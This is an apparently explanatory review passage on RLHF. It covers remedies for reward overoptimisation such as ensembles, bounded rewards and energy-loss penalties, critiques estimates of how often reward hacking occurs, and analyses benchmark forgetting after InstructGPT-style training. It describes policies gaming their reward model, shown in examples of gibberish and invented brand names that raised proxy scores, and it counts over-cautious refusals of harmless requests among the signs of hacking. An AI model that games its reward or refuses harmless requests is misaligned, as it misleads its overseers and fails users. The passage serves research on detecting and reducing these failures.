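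Separate pretraining is also far too expensive for most teams, and much of the later work has tried to make ensembles cheaper. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several approaches, including putting several output heads on a shared network, training a small set of extra weights for each member (LoRA), and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three heads reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models. By Eisenstein's argument, the heads should miss more, since they share everything except the last layer. Perhaps the results were similar only because the three separate models weren't very diverse either. In a comparison that *UMM-RM* cites, LoRA ensembles resisted hacking better than ensembles of heads.

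### Bounded rewards

If all the reward models overrate padding, one can still limit how much the policy gains from a very high score. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Jiayi Fu and colleagues argue that the reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, preference as reward (PAR), compares the policy's response y with M responses from the reference model:

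$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

With one reference response, an answer with the same raw score as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. Scoring one point higher raises the reward to 0.73, a gain of 0.23, but going from five points higher to six adds only 0.004. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so it begins where the curve is steepest, and each further point adds less as its scores rise into the range where hacking is most likely. In the team's runs, this predicted preference tracked an outside judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, and became unreliable beyond that.

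Fu and colleagues give a second reason for the limit. Very large rewards make the return vary so much between responses that PPO's value model cannot predict it, so the advantages become erratic and the policy takes oversized steps. They prove that with rewards between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1−γ)², where γ is the factor by which PPO discounts rewards for each additional token of delay. But they set γ to 0.999, which makes the bound a million. The measured value-model loss, which stayed lower and steadier with PAR, is better evidence than the theorem.

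The main experiment compared plain PPO, PAR and seven other remedies, each used to train Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for one pass over the prompts. DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained models' answers with the SFT model's, with a statistical correction for length, and also graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

| Training | Win rate against SFT | MT-Bench (of 10) | Length (SFT = 1) |
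|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50% | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Separate length score, discarded before PPO (ODIN) | 0% | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Regularisation of the reward model | 0% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Standardising by the running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 | 1.7 |
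| Averaged weights of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.1 | 1.3 |

A win rate near zero means the policy's answers had become almost useless. One plain-PPO policy answered a request for presentation slides about chips in aerospace with text about "cosmic threads VELCRO-ing silicon's sacred architectural realm". The proxy reward was still rising, so this was reward hacking rather than a broken run. ODIN, which is meant to remove length bias, produced the longest answers of all.

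The table only partly supports the two principles. Clipping also bounds the reward, but the bounds rise with the running average, and it failed completely. Simple rescaling, which does not level off, came within four points of PAR. The comparison is also confounded because all the runs used the same KL coefficient, 0.005, which weighs more heavily against a reward squeezed into a range of 1 than against a raw score with a wider range. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a relatively stronger KL penalty. This is plausible because raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in the team's plain-PPO runs lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate.

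In a second pass over the prompts, PAR's win rate stayed high while those of the runners-up, the rescaling method and WARM, declined. Fu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that PAR's best checkpoint was hardly better than those of other runs. PAR makes it easier to stop training at the right time, and a plateau in the training reward is a usable signal of when to stop.

They repeated the comparison with plain PPO on four base models, using a different dataset and GPT-5-nano as judge. When plain PPO trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the proxy reward first rose without real improvement, then collapsed as the win rate fell to zero. PAR prevented this, as it did with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Qwen3-4B was stable with or without PAR. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no value model to destabilise. Llama 3.1's win rate under GRPO still fell from 68% to 52% without PAR, and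 ended near 62% with it. DPO reached about 74% on the same data.

Two of the researchers checked 200 of the judge's comparisons by hand. They agreed with the judge on about 75% of them and with each other on 78%.

### A penalty on energy loss

The repairs so far work on the reward model's scores. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, looked for a sign of hacking inside the policy. At each token, every layer of a language model receives a list of numbers, its input hidden state, and passes on another list. Miao and colleagues add up the absolute values in each list, call the sum its energy, and define the energy loss of a layer as the difference:

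$$\Delta E(x) = \lVert h^{\text{in}}(x) \rVert_1 - \lVert h^{\text{out}}(x) \rVert_1$$

If three numbers 3, −2 and 1 go in, the energy is 6. If 2, −1 and 1 come out, it is 4, and the loss is 2. For a whole response they average over its tokens. In PPO runs with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the energy loss of the final layer rose steadily, and it rose most for the responses that looked hacked. Their method, EPPO, therefore subtracts any change in this quantity from the reward:

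$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E^{\text{SFT}}(x) - \Delta E^{\text{policy}}(x)\big|$$

EPPO computes the SFT model's energy loss only once per prompt, before PPO begins. Unlike a KL penalty, it doesn't penalize the model for choosing different tokens as long as the final layer's energy loss stays close to the SFT model's.

GPT-4 compared EPPO's answers with those of other methods on the AlpacaFarm test prompts. All the policies started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

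| Opponent | EPPO wins | Ties | EPPO loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| PPO with a length penalty | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 57% | 27% | 16% |
| Averaged weights of six reward models (WARM) | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| Ensemble of five, variance penalty | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| Ensemble of five, minimum | 45% | 32% | 23% |
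| InfoRM, a reward model trained to ignore irrelevant information | 39% | 36% | 25% |

The ensemble rows fit the results of Coste and colleagues, since the two cautious rules were harder to beat than the mean. The KL comparison also looks fair, because Miao and colleagues tried five coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.5 and used the best, 0.01, in the main comparison. Two human annotators gave EPPO a similar lead over PPO with a KL penalty, with 49% wins to 19% losses. However, the team also picked η by hand for each model and task to get the best results.

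It is less clear why energy loss should have anything to do with hacking. Miao and colleagues offer a theorem about the mutual information between prompt and response, which measures how much the response depends on the prompt. Hacked answers tend to drift away from the question, so low mutual information would be a bad sign. The theorem states that

$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\, E\big[(\Delta E(X) + \alpha)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

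where σ is a positive constant and α is the average energy coming out of the layer minus the average energy going in. By that definition α is simply the average energy loss with its sign reversed. The expectation on the right is therefore the variance of the energy loss, and its average level cancels out. If training raised the energy loss of every response by the same amount, the bound would not move. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a higher average energy loss to weaken the link between prompt and response.

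A second theorem in the paper holds up better. It bounds the same mutual information from above by the squared energy of the layer's output, which did fall during training. But the mutual information need not fall when its upper bound does.

The measurements are more persuasive. The team tested how much responses depended on their prompts by comparing each response's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, with and without the prompt. The score is the fraction by which the prompt lowers perplexity, so a drop from 20 to 8 gives 0.6. Responses with very high energy loss had lower scores. The evidence for EPPO is thus a correlation and good win rates. The penalty makes energy loss, a symptom of hacking, into a second proxy, so a policy under heavier optimisation might learn to hack while keeping its energy loss steady.

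### Retraining the reward model between rounds

All these methods leave the reward model unchanged while the policy's outputs move away from the text the reward model was trained on. Iterated RLHF reduces this mismatch by updating the reward model. After a round of PPO, people compare answers from the new policy, the team retrains the reward model on those comparisons, and another round of PPO begins.

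Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small Pythia models. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies 70 or 160 million, while a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. Each round raises three questions about what to carry over from earlier rounds, and they tried three answers to each:

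| | Nothing carried over | Everything carried over | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only | All rounds together | An equal-sized sample across rounds |
| Reward models | Latest one only | Ensemble of all | Average of their weights |
| Starting policy | The SFT model again | The last policy | A blend of the last policy's weights and its starting weights |

Overoptimisation shrank with each round as the proxies came closer to the gold model. For most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Training on all the comparisons together worked much better than the other ways of handling the data. However, it also gives the reward model up to four times as many comparisons, and more data reduces overoptimisation even in a single round. The sampling option, which keeps the amount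 of data constant, was part of the worst combination tested.

The starting policy matters because a new reward model can stop rewarding an exploit but cannot restore what the policy has lost. Wolf and colleagues found that policies carried over from an earlier round, in full or as a blend, often failed to recover if that round had overoptimised. They point to a loss of variety as one danger. If one exploit has replaced nearly everything else, the policy may never sample the better answers, so the corrected reward cannot reinforce them.

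The KL penalty does not protect against this when it measures drift from each round's starting point, as it did for the blended policies. A policy that ended one round badly then starts the next with a KL of zero, and is penalised for returning to its earlier behaviour. Restarting from the SFT model each round was more robust, but it discards the earlier optimisation and limits how much the policy can improve.

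Retraining also can't correct the people who supply the comparisons, as the copied summaries of 2019 showed.

### How often a response is hacked

Experiments on remedies are a poor guide to how much reward hacking there is to repair, because researchers usually pick settings in which plain PPO goes wrong, so that a remedy has something to fix. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, tries to count how often hacking occurs. The policies are of GPT-2 size, and each saved checkpoint answers the same 64 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model scores the answers from two successive checkpoints, and a Claude model rates their helpfulness from 1 to 10. Abahana then classifies each pair of answers by the direction in which each score moves.

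| Reward-model score | Judge's score | Abahana's class | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 10 |
| Only one of the two changed | | Mixed or ambiguous | 126 |

The counts are for PPO without a KL penalty, the condition with the most hacking. It produced 256 transitions, and 37 of them is 14.45%. (A separate label, evaluator gaming, applies when a second judge, from OpenAI, moves in the opposite direction to the first.)

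Some of these cases look real. In one from a related run, a reply about tax software mentioned H&R Block and TurboTax at the first checkpoint, but the invented "UberTax" and "LyftTax" at the next. The reward model's score went up, while one judge's score dropped from 6 to 2 and the other's from 7 to 4.

But the count as a whole could come from noise. If both scores moved at random, the 120 cases in which both changed would on average split evenly into the four classes, 30 in each. The actual counts are 37, 26, 27 and 30. A chi-square test, which adds up the squared gaps divided by the expected count, gives (49 + 16 + 9 + 0)/30, or about 2.5. With four classes, chance alone produces a value at least this large nearly half the time. An even split would also put 30 of the 256 cases (11.7%) under reward hacking even if no hacking had occurred.

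PPO pushes the proxy reward up, so if hacking were common, "proxy up, judge down" should clearly outnumber "proxy down, judge up". The difference is seven cases. Across all 1,920 transitions in the study, these two classes hold 127 and 122 cases, while the two in which the scores move together hold 100 and 99. These counts are slight evidence that the reward model and the judge disagree about what is better, but hardly any evidence of hacking in particular.

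Reference models that PPO was not training provide direct evidence that the judge was noisy. In 418 of their 512 transitions, neither score changed, and in the other 94 only one did. Most likely, Claude rated an identical reply twice and gave two different numbers, which would have happened in 18% of transitions. Abahana took a single rating per reply and counted any change above 0.00000001 as a movement. Raising the threshold to 0.2 reduces the total for reward hacking from 127 to 86.

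Noise of this kind may also explain part of the study's early-warning result. A simple model predicted which transitions would count as hacking, with an AUC of 0.82 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The strongest predictor was a high score from the judge before the transition, and a low reward-model score also predicted hacking. A judge's score that is high by luck will tend to fall at the next rating, and a reward-model score that is low by luck will tend to rise. When both happen, the transition counts as hacking, even if the quality of the answers has not changed.

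Abahana also tried a method related to the ensemble that needs less compute. It scores each answer four times with random parts of the reward model's output head switched off, then subtracts the spread of the scores from the reward. The hacking share fell from 14.45% to 11.33% with a small penalty and to 10.94% with a larger one. The confidence intervals for both reductions include zero, and Abahana treats the reductions only as a hint. Abahana also acknowledges the limitations of the models' scale, the lack of repeated training runs and the absence of human ratings.

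Miao and colleagues label hacking in a different way. They give GPT-4 a prompt, one response and three criteria. The response counts as hacked if it contains a lot of irrelevant material, refuses a harmless request out of excessive caution, or repeats the same idea. Two human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of 200 cases. Labeling each response by its own content avoids the problem of two noisy scores, but the label doesn't involve the reward model. A rambling answer counts as hacked even if it scored badly or the SFT model rambled just as much, while a fabricated statistic or a flattering falsehood meets none of the criteria. High agreement is also less reassuring when hacking is rare. If 2% of responses were truly hacked and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 2.5% of the rest, more than half of the flagged responses would be false alarms.

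A sound estimate would have to measure such errors and correct for them. If p is the true share of hacked responses, s the chance that the method flags a hacked one and f the chance that it flags a sound one, then the flagged share is q = sp + f(1 − p), and so

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

If q is Abahana's 14.45%, f is the 11.7% that random movement would produce, and s is a guess of 80%, the true share comes out at 4%, with an uncertainty range that easily includes zero. One could measure f properly by running the whole procedure on two sets of answers sampled from the same frozen checkpoint, since any hacking detected there would be a false alarm. Measuring s requires answers that careful people with sources and enough time have already identified as hacked.

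The answer would still apply only to a particular kind of model, set of prompts and amount of optimisation, since a policy that works well at 5 nats can fail badly by 50. Getting it would also take far more than 64 prompts. Estimating a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 independent responses. These should come from several training runs, because an exploit that emerges early in a single run can appear throughout a sample drawn only from that run.

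## InstructGPT's benchmark losses and the pretraining mix

Forgetting is easier to measure than reward hacking, and Ouyang and colleagues tested all three sizes of InstructGPT for it on standard benchmarks. The clearest losses were in answering questions about a passage (SQuAD, DROP and QuAC), translating French into English, and picking the most plausible continuation of a scene (HellaSwag).

### Which scores fell

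The scores below come from prompts with two to 15 worked examples, which showed every model the expected answer format. HellaSwag is scored by accuracy. Translation is scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and the other three benchmarks by F1, which measures word overlap with the expected answer. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
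|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1.3 billion | 58.9 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| | 6 billion | 62.3 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| | 175 billion | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 1.3 billion | 25.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| | 6 billion | 30.1 | 31.0 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| | 175 billion | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC | 1.3 billion | 36.0 | 36.0 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
| | 6 billion | 41.8 | 43.1 | 40.6 | 42.4 |
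| | 175 billion | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | 1.3 billion | 31.4 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| | 6 billion | 35.5 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
| | 175 billion | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 1.3 billion | 55.0 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 55.9 |
| | 6 billion | 67.7 | 65.7 | 67.1 | 69.4 |
| | 175 billion | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Plain PPO scored below GPT-3 in all 15 comparisons, and the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, lost the most on each of these benchmarks. It dropped 17.8 points on SQuAD and 13.4 on translation, but only 3.2 on HellaSwag. On some other tests it did as well as before or better. It classified the sentiment of film reviews as accurately as before, and its accuracy at judging whether one statement follows from another rose from 61% to 71%.

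The difference between the SFT and PPO columns doesn't quite measure the effect of PPO, because PPO didn't start from the models in the SFT column. Those models were trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, whereas PPO started from models trained on them for only two, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. This probably explains how the smallest PPO model could beat the SFT model on SQuAD. Still, the SFT column shows that imitation alone can lower scores a lot, particularly on SQuAD and translation.

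It is also unclear from the scores how much of the loss is real forgetting. F1 combines the share of the model's words that appear in the expected answer with the share of the expected words that the model gave. For example, one DROP question asks which age group was the second largest, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that answers "People aged 25 to 44 came second" is right but scores only 60 out of 100, because four of its seven words aren't in the expected answer. SQuAD also contains questions that the passage can't answer, for which the model has to write "Not in background". A model that has learned to be helpful might try to answer anyway.

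Worked examples should recover much of this loss if the problem is only format. On DROP, they cut the gap between the largest GPT-3 and its PPO version from 14.5 points to 7.5. The gap shrank less on SQuAD, from 20.6 to 17.8, and on translation, from 14.8 to 13.4. So about half of the DROP loss looks like suppression, while most of the loss on the other two remained even when examples showed the model what to do. The team didn't test whether a brief round of retraining would have reversed the remaining loss.

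### The pretraining term as replay

The remedy in the last column, which Ouyang and colleagues call PPO-ptx, adds one term to the PPO objective:

$$E_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big( r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \Big) + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\log\pi(x)$$

The first part is the usual reward with its KL penalty. The second is the pretraining objective, multiplied by γ (gamma). It rewards the policy for giving a high probability to x, a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. For each small batch, the team computed one gradient from PPO and another from pretraining text, then updated the model's weights with their sum.

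This is replay, because the model keeps training on its old task while it learns the new one. To see why it protects old abilities without blocking new ones, suppose the pretraining loss is lowest when two of the model's weights are zero. Moving the first weight by d raises the loss by 5d², and moving the second by d raises it by 0.005d². PPO pushes on both with a constant force of 1. Replay pushes back with the slope of the loss, which is 10d for the first weight and 0.01d for the second. The forces balance when the first has moved by 0.1 and the second by 100. The policy can therefore change a great deal, but mainly in directions where its loss on ordinary text rises slowly.

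Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. The pretraining and reward terms have different scales, so this γ does not mean that pretraining counted 28 times as much as the reward. They used about two million pretraining passages, eight for every response that PPO generated, which doubled the training time. With four passages per response, the pretraining loss often rose gradually during the run.

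With examples in the prompt, replaying pretraining data (PPO-ptx) restored the largest model's SQuAD score to GPT-3's level and raised its HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but its translation score remained three points lower. Results were weaker without examples. On DROP, the largest model scored 13.1 after plain PPO and 15.2 after PPO-ptx, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. With examples, the PPO-ptx model came within two points of GPT-3 on DROP, so it had kept most of the skill but no longer applied it without examples.

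Replay also preserves behavior that alignment is supposed to remove. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, which are common in pretraining text. The smallest GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers to 19% of the questions. Plain PPO raised this to 52%, but PPO-ptx raised it to only 29%. The largest model lost less of its gain, scoring 75% after plain PPO and 69% after PPO-ptx. Adding the pretraining term hardly changed contractors' overall preferences.

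The protection also weakened as training continued. When the team trained the smallest model for twice as many episodes, its SQuAD and DROP scores began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### Why a stronger KL penalty did not help

Raising β without the pretraining mix did not fully restore performance on SQuAD and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. Ouyang and colleagues tested this simpler fix, which needs no pretraining data, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They removed the pretraining term and raised β in steps up to 2.0, 100 times the default. They also measured drift from the original GPT-3 instead of the SFT model, so that the penalty would not preserve damage already done by SFT.

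The KL penalty covers only the training prompts, and few of those resembled SQuAD or DROP. Nearly half of the prompts in the related reward-model dataset asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and only 2.6% asked questions about a supplied passage. If one training prompt in 1,000 asks for a translation, and the policy has drifted by 50 nats on translation but by only 5 on everything else, the average drift is 5.045 nats. Undoing all the extra drift on translation would reduce the average by just 0.045 nats, so a stronger penalty would mostly undo what the policy has learned about ordinary requests, which lowers the reward.

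Limiting drift on the training prompts can still protect other tasks indirectly, because all tasks share the same weights, but it is not guaranteed to. The pretraining term applies to a much wider range of text, including passages like those in SQuAD and DROP.

### Larger models that gained

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported almost the opposite result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also used PPO, on models of up to 52 billion parameters, but did not mix in pretraining data. Their small models' average score on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and story completion fell after RLHF. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models' average score rose when the prompt contained no examples and stayed level when it included some.

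That combination suggests that RLHF taught the large models little that was new but, in the opposite of suppression, made them more likely to use what they already knew when the prompt had no examples. The smallest InstructGPT model showed a similar pattern on film reviews, where plain PPO raised accuracy from 59% to 82% without examples but lowered it from 84% to 79% with them.

Code gave the same pattern. Bai and colleagues took models that had already had extra training on Python and put them through ordinary RLHF, with hardly any code in the conversations. The small ones became worse at writing functions and the larger ones better. (The team left out the 3-billion-parameter model because its training wouldn't stay stable.)

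They give two reasons for caution about the effect of size. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data was closer to what the largest models would write than to what the small ones would. Listing the possible answers in the benchmark prompts also tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

Model size can't fully explain the difference, since OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model lost the most. The two teams also used different kinds of benchmarks. Five of Anthropic's seven are multiple choice, where the model only has to favour the right option. OpenAI's worst losses came on tasks where the model writes an answer and a script compares it with the expected text. TriviaQA, the one benchmark on which Anthropic's large models did not improve, also asks for a written answer. On HellaSwag, which both teams used, the results differ only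 slightly, with a loss of about three points for OpenAI and a gain for Anthropic. Bai and colleagues also had no demonstration stage. They started from models trained to behave as if a fixed prompt were always present, which disturbs a model less than imitating thousands of new texts.

### Calibration and variety of output

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares a much stronger model before and after RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams, the pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained one 74.0%. But its calibration got worse. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between probability and accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points to 7.4.

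This could happen without any loss of knowledge because pretraining and PPO have different objectives. Pretraining loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so if a sentence continues one way 70% of the time, the model does best by giving that continuation a probability of 70%. PPO's objective does not have this property. Suppose the pretrained model gives answer A 70% and answer B 30%, and the reward model scores A 0.1 points higher. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by e⁵, or about 148, and gives A a probability of 99.7%. It still ranks A above B, but the probability it gives A no longer reflects how often A is right.

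The InstructGPT results show a trace of this narrowing. One test presents two versions of a sentence about someone at work, one with "he" and one with "she", and measures how evenly a model divides its probability between them. The score is an entropy in bits, where 1 is an even split and 0 is complete certainty. The largest GPT-3 averaged 0.74, the SFT model 0.50, plain PPO 0.62 and PPO-ptx 0.74. So replay undid the narrowing on this test, as one would expect from a term that rewards the model for assigning probabilities that match real text. But on a second test of this kind, PPO-ptx was narrower than plain PPO when the prompt told the model to be respectful.

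Bai and colleagues mention that RL also usually makes a model's output distribution much narrower. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues studied this directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Their PPO models handled unfamiliar inputs better than their SFT models but gave much more similar responses to any one prompt.

Whether the losses of calibration and variety count as forgetting depends on the task. The pretrained model could assign accurate probabilities and the fine-tuned model does so badly, so the loss of calibration appears to fit the definition. But if one fixed adjustment, such as flattening all the probabilities by the same factor, makes them accurate again, the information was still there and "suppressed" is the better word. Variety is less of an ability in its own right. Nobody is worse off if a model gives the same correct answer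 every time, and expected reward does not depend on variety. Losing variety matters when the task needs it, for example when a writer wants 20 different plots or a researcher wants a model to imitate the spread of answers in a survey. Even then, the ability is forgotten only if the model can no longer produce the variety when asked.

Narrow output also makes other properties of a model harder to measure. Bai and colleagues' RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as plain language models to continue a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. A benchmark that compares the probabilities of two gendered words is therefore comparing words these models would hardly ever write, and mostly measures noise.

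### Averaging the weights from before and after

Replay needs the pretraining data, which most developers don't publish. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found that a much simpler method often does better. One takes the weights from before RLHF, θ₀, and the weights from after it, θ, and mixes them:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

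This is the old model at α = 0 and the new one at α = 1. Trying many values of α takes very little compute because no further training is needed.

An idealised case shows why the mixture can be better than a plain compromise. Suppose the new model is at the peak of the reward and the old one is at the peak of the benchmark score. Both curves are flat near their peaks. If each falls with the square of the distance from its peak, the model halfway between the two keeps 75% of the reward gain with only 25% of the benchmark loss. At α = 0.2, it keeps 36% of the gain with 4% of the loss.

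Lin and colleagues ran most of their experiments with rejection-sampling fine-tuning rather than PPO, training OpenLLaMA-3B to imitate its own best-of-32 responses. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation scores fell steadily, while common-sense reasoning scores improved at first and then fell too. They compared these scores with those of the instruction-tuned model, so their results don't include any earlier losses from SFT.

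They then plotted reward against benchmark score for each remedy, with one point for each setting, such as each value of α. Weight averaging had the best trade-off curve almost everywhere, keeping more of the benchmark score at a given reward than stopping early, penalizing the distance between old and new weights, or training only a small set of extra weights (LoRA).

One comparison did use PPO, and its results are consistent with OpenAI's experience. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.2 reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. The model collapsed during training at smaller coefficients, so they couldn't be tested properly.

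Replay did better than the KL penalty. It also did better than averaging on reading comprehension, but worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which is only about 0.13% of what OpenLLaMA had been trained on. InstructGPT's replay had also repaired reading comprehension better than translation. Replay probably helps translation less because a random sample of pretraining text contains few translated sentences, so the model gets little practice at it.

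The effect of averaging depends on which layers are averaged. Lin and colleagues split the 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the other two with their RLHF weights. Averaging the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They found the same result in models they had trained with PPO and DPO.

Their explanation starts from a simplified model in which each network relies on n features, any of which may fail on a new input. If two networks solve similar tasks with different features, the averaged network can use both sets, which are less likely to all fail at once. It behaves as if it had 2n features when the sets don't overlap, and gains nothing when they are identical. If the tasks have nothing in common, one network's features are no use for the other's task. Early layers represent words and simple patterns that every task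 needs, so averaging should help there. Later layers are more specialised, so averaging them involves a trade-off between the old task and the new one. The theory covers a simple classifier, so the experiment with the three blocks is better evidence for real language models.

The team therefore gave each block its own α. They fixed the average of the three values, which roughly fixes the amount of forgetting, and searched for the split that made the averaged model most likely to generate the RLHF model's high-reward responses. This beat a single α across the trade-off curve. Using six or nine blocks was slightly worse than using three, probably because the extra freedom let the search increase reward in ways that lowered benchmark scores.

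Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and say that it reduced forgetting without hurting alignment. The claim is surprising because, by their formula, this setting keeps only a fifth of the change in weights. It also seems at odds with their remark that all the basic remedies lowered the reward. They did run a check with another judge, GPT-4, on Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO. The win rate was 8.1% before averaging by blocks and 9.3% after, while the translation score rose from 36.6 to 37.2. These results show no obvious harm, though a one-point difference in win rate is about the size of the sampling error.

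### Replay, projection and data selection in 2026

Work from 2026 has made replay possible without the original data. The experiments described here did not test any of the three methods below with PPO, so they show what can reduce forgetting in a language model, but not what would have prevented InstructGPT's benchmark losses.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, let the model write its own replay data. Before fine-tuning, they freeze a copy of the model and sample text from it. During fine-tuning they add a penalty:

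$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

Marek's penalty resembles the KL penalty that failed for InstructGPT, but it differs in two ways. It covers the text the old model writes by itself, not just responses to the new task's prompts. It also measures KL divergence in the opposite direction, so it is large when the new model stops producing something the old one produced. Suppose the old model wrote French 1% of the time and the new one does so once in a million, with nothing else changed. Marek's penalty is 0.08 nats, while the RLHF version would be only 0.01 nats, even if measured on the same text.

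The team got replay text from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, by prompting it with only the marker that opens a document. The model generated text much like its pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. The team then used supervised learning to fine-tune the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Without replay, its scores on general-knowledge benchmarks fell. The KL penalty on text the model had generated almost entirely prevented this, as did the same penalty on text from another model's public training data.

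The effect of replay depended on how it was scored. When the team trained Llama to predict the other model's data with the usual token-by-token loss, Llama forgot more than it did without replay. This may be because Llama had to learn the unfamiliar text, whereas the KL penalty only discourages changes to its existing predictions. Selective rehearsal, a related method used in RLHF, also chooses which examples the model practises.

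Replay can't help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained English and Spanish models with 6 million parameters, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model that had been trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. One trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. If models of different sizes are trained on the same amount of text, the small ones will be nearer this limit. That might be part of why Anthropic's small models lost benchmark performance, but it can't explain why OpenAI's largest model lost the most.

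A second approach changes the update itself. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues take a few small datasets of general skills, such as reasoning and coding, and compute the gradient of the loss on each. Together these gradients span the directions in which a small step would change the general skills. The method then removes that part from every safety update:

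$$\tilde g = g - U(U^{\top} g)$$

Here g is the safety gradient and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected directions. If the only protected direction is (1, 0) and g is (−3, 4), the method keeps (0, 4). Training moves against the gradient, so the original step would have raised the general-skills loss at a rate of 3, while the projected step leaves it unchanged. This holds only for small steps, and the team recomputes the protected directions during training. The method also removes more of the gradient than it needs to. If g were (3, 4), the first component would have improved general skills, but the projection would still remove it.

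Sun and colleagues report that, with SFT followed by DPO, the average gain over the starting model rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. These averages combine tests of safety and general ability, so we cannot tell from them how much of the improvement came from less forgetting.

Another option is to keep the algorithm and change the data. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) asked which preference pairs do the most damage in DPO. Their first measure is the reference margin, the difference in average log probability per token between the preferred and the rejected answer before training. If the margin is very positive, the model already favours the preferred answer, so training on the pair changes the weights for little benefit. If it is very negative,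 the model strongly favours the rejected answer, and reversing that preference takes a large change.

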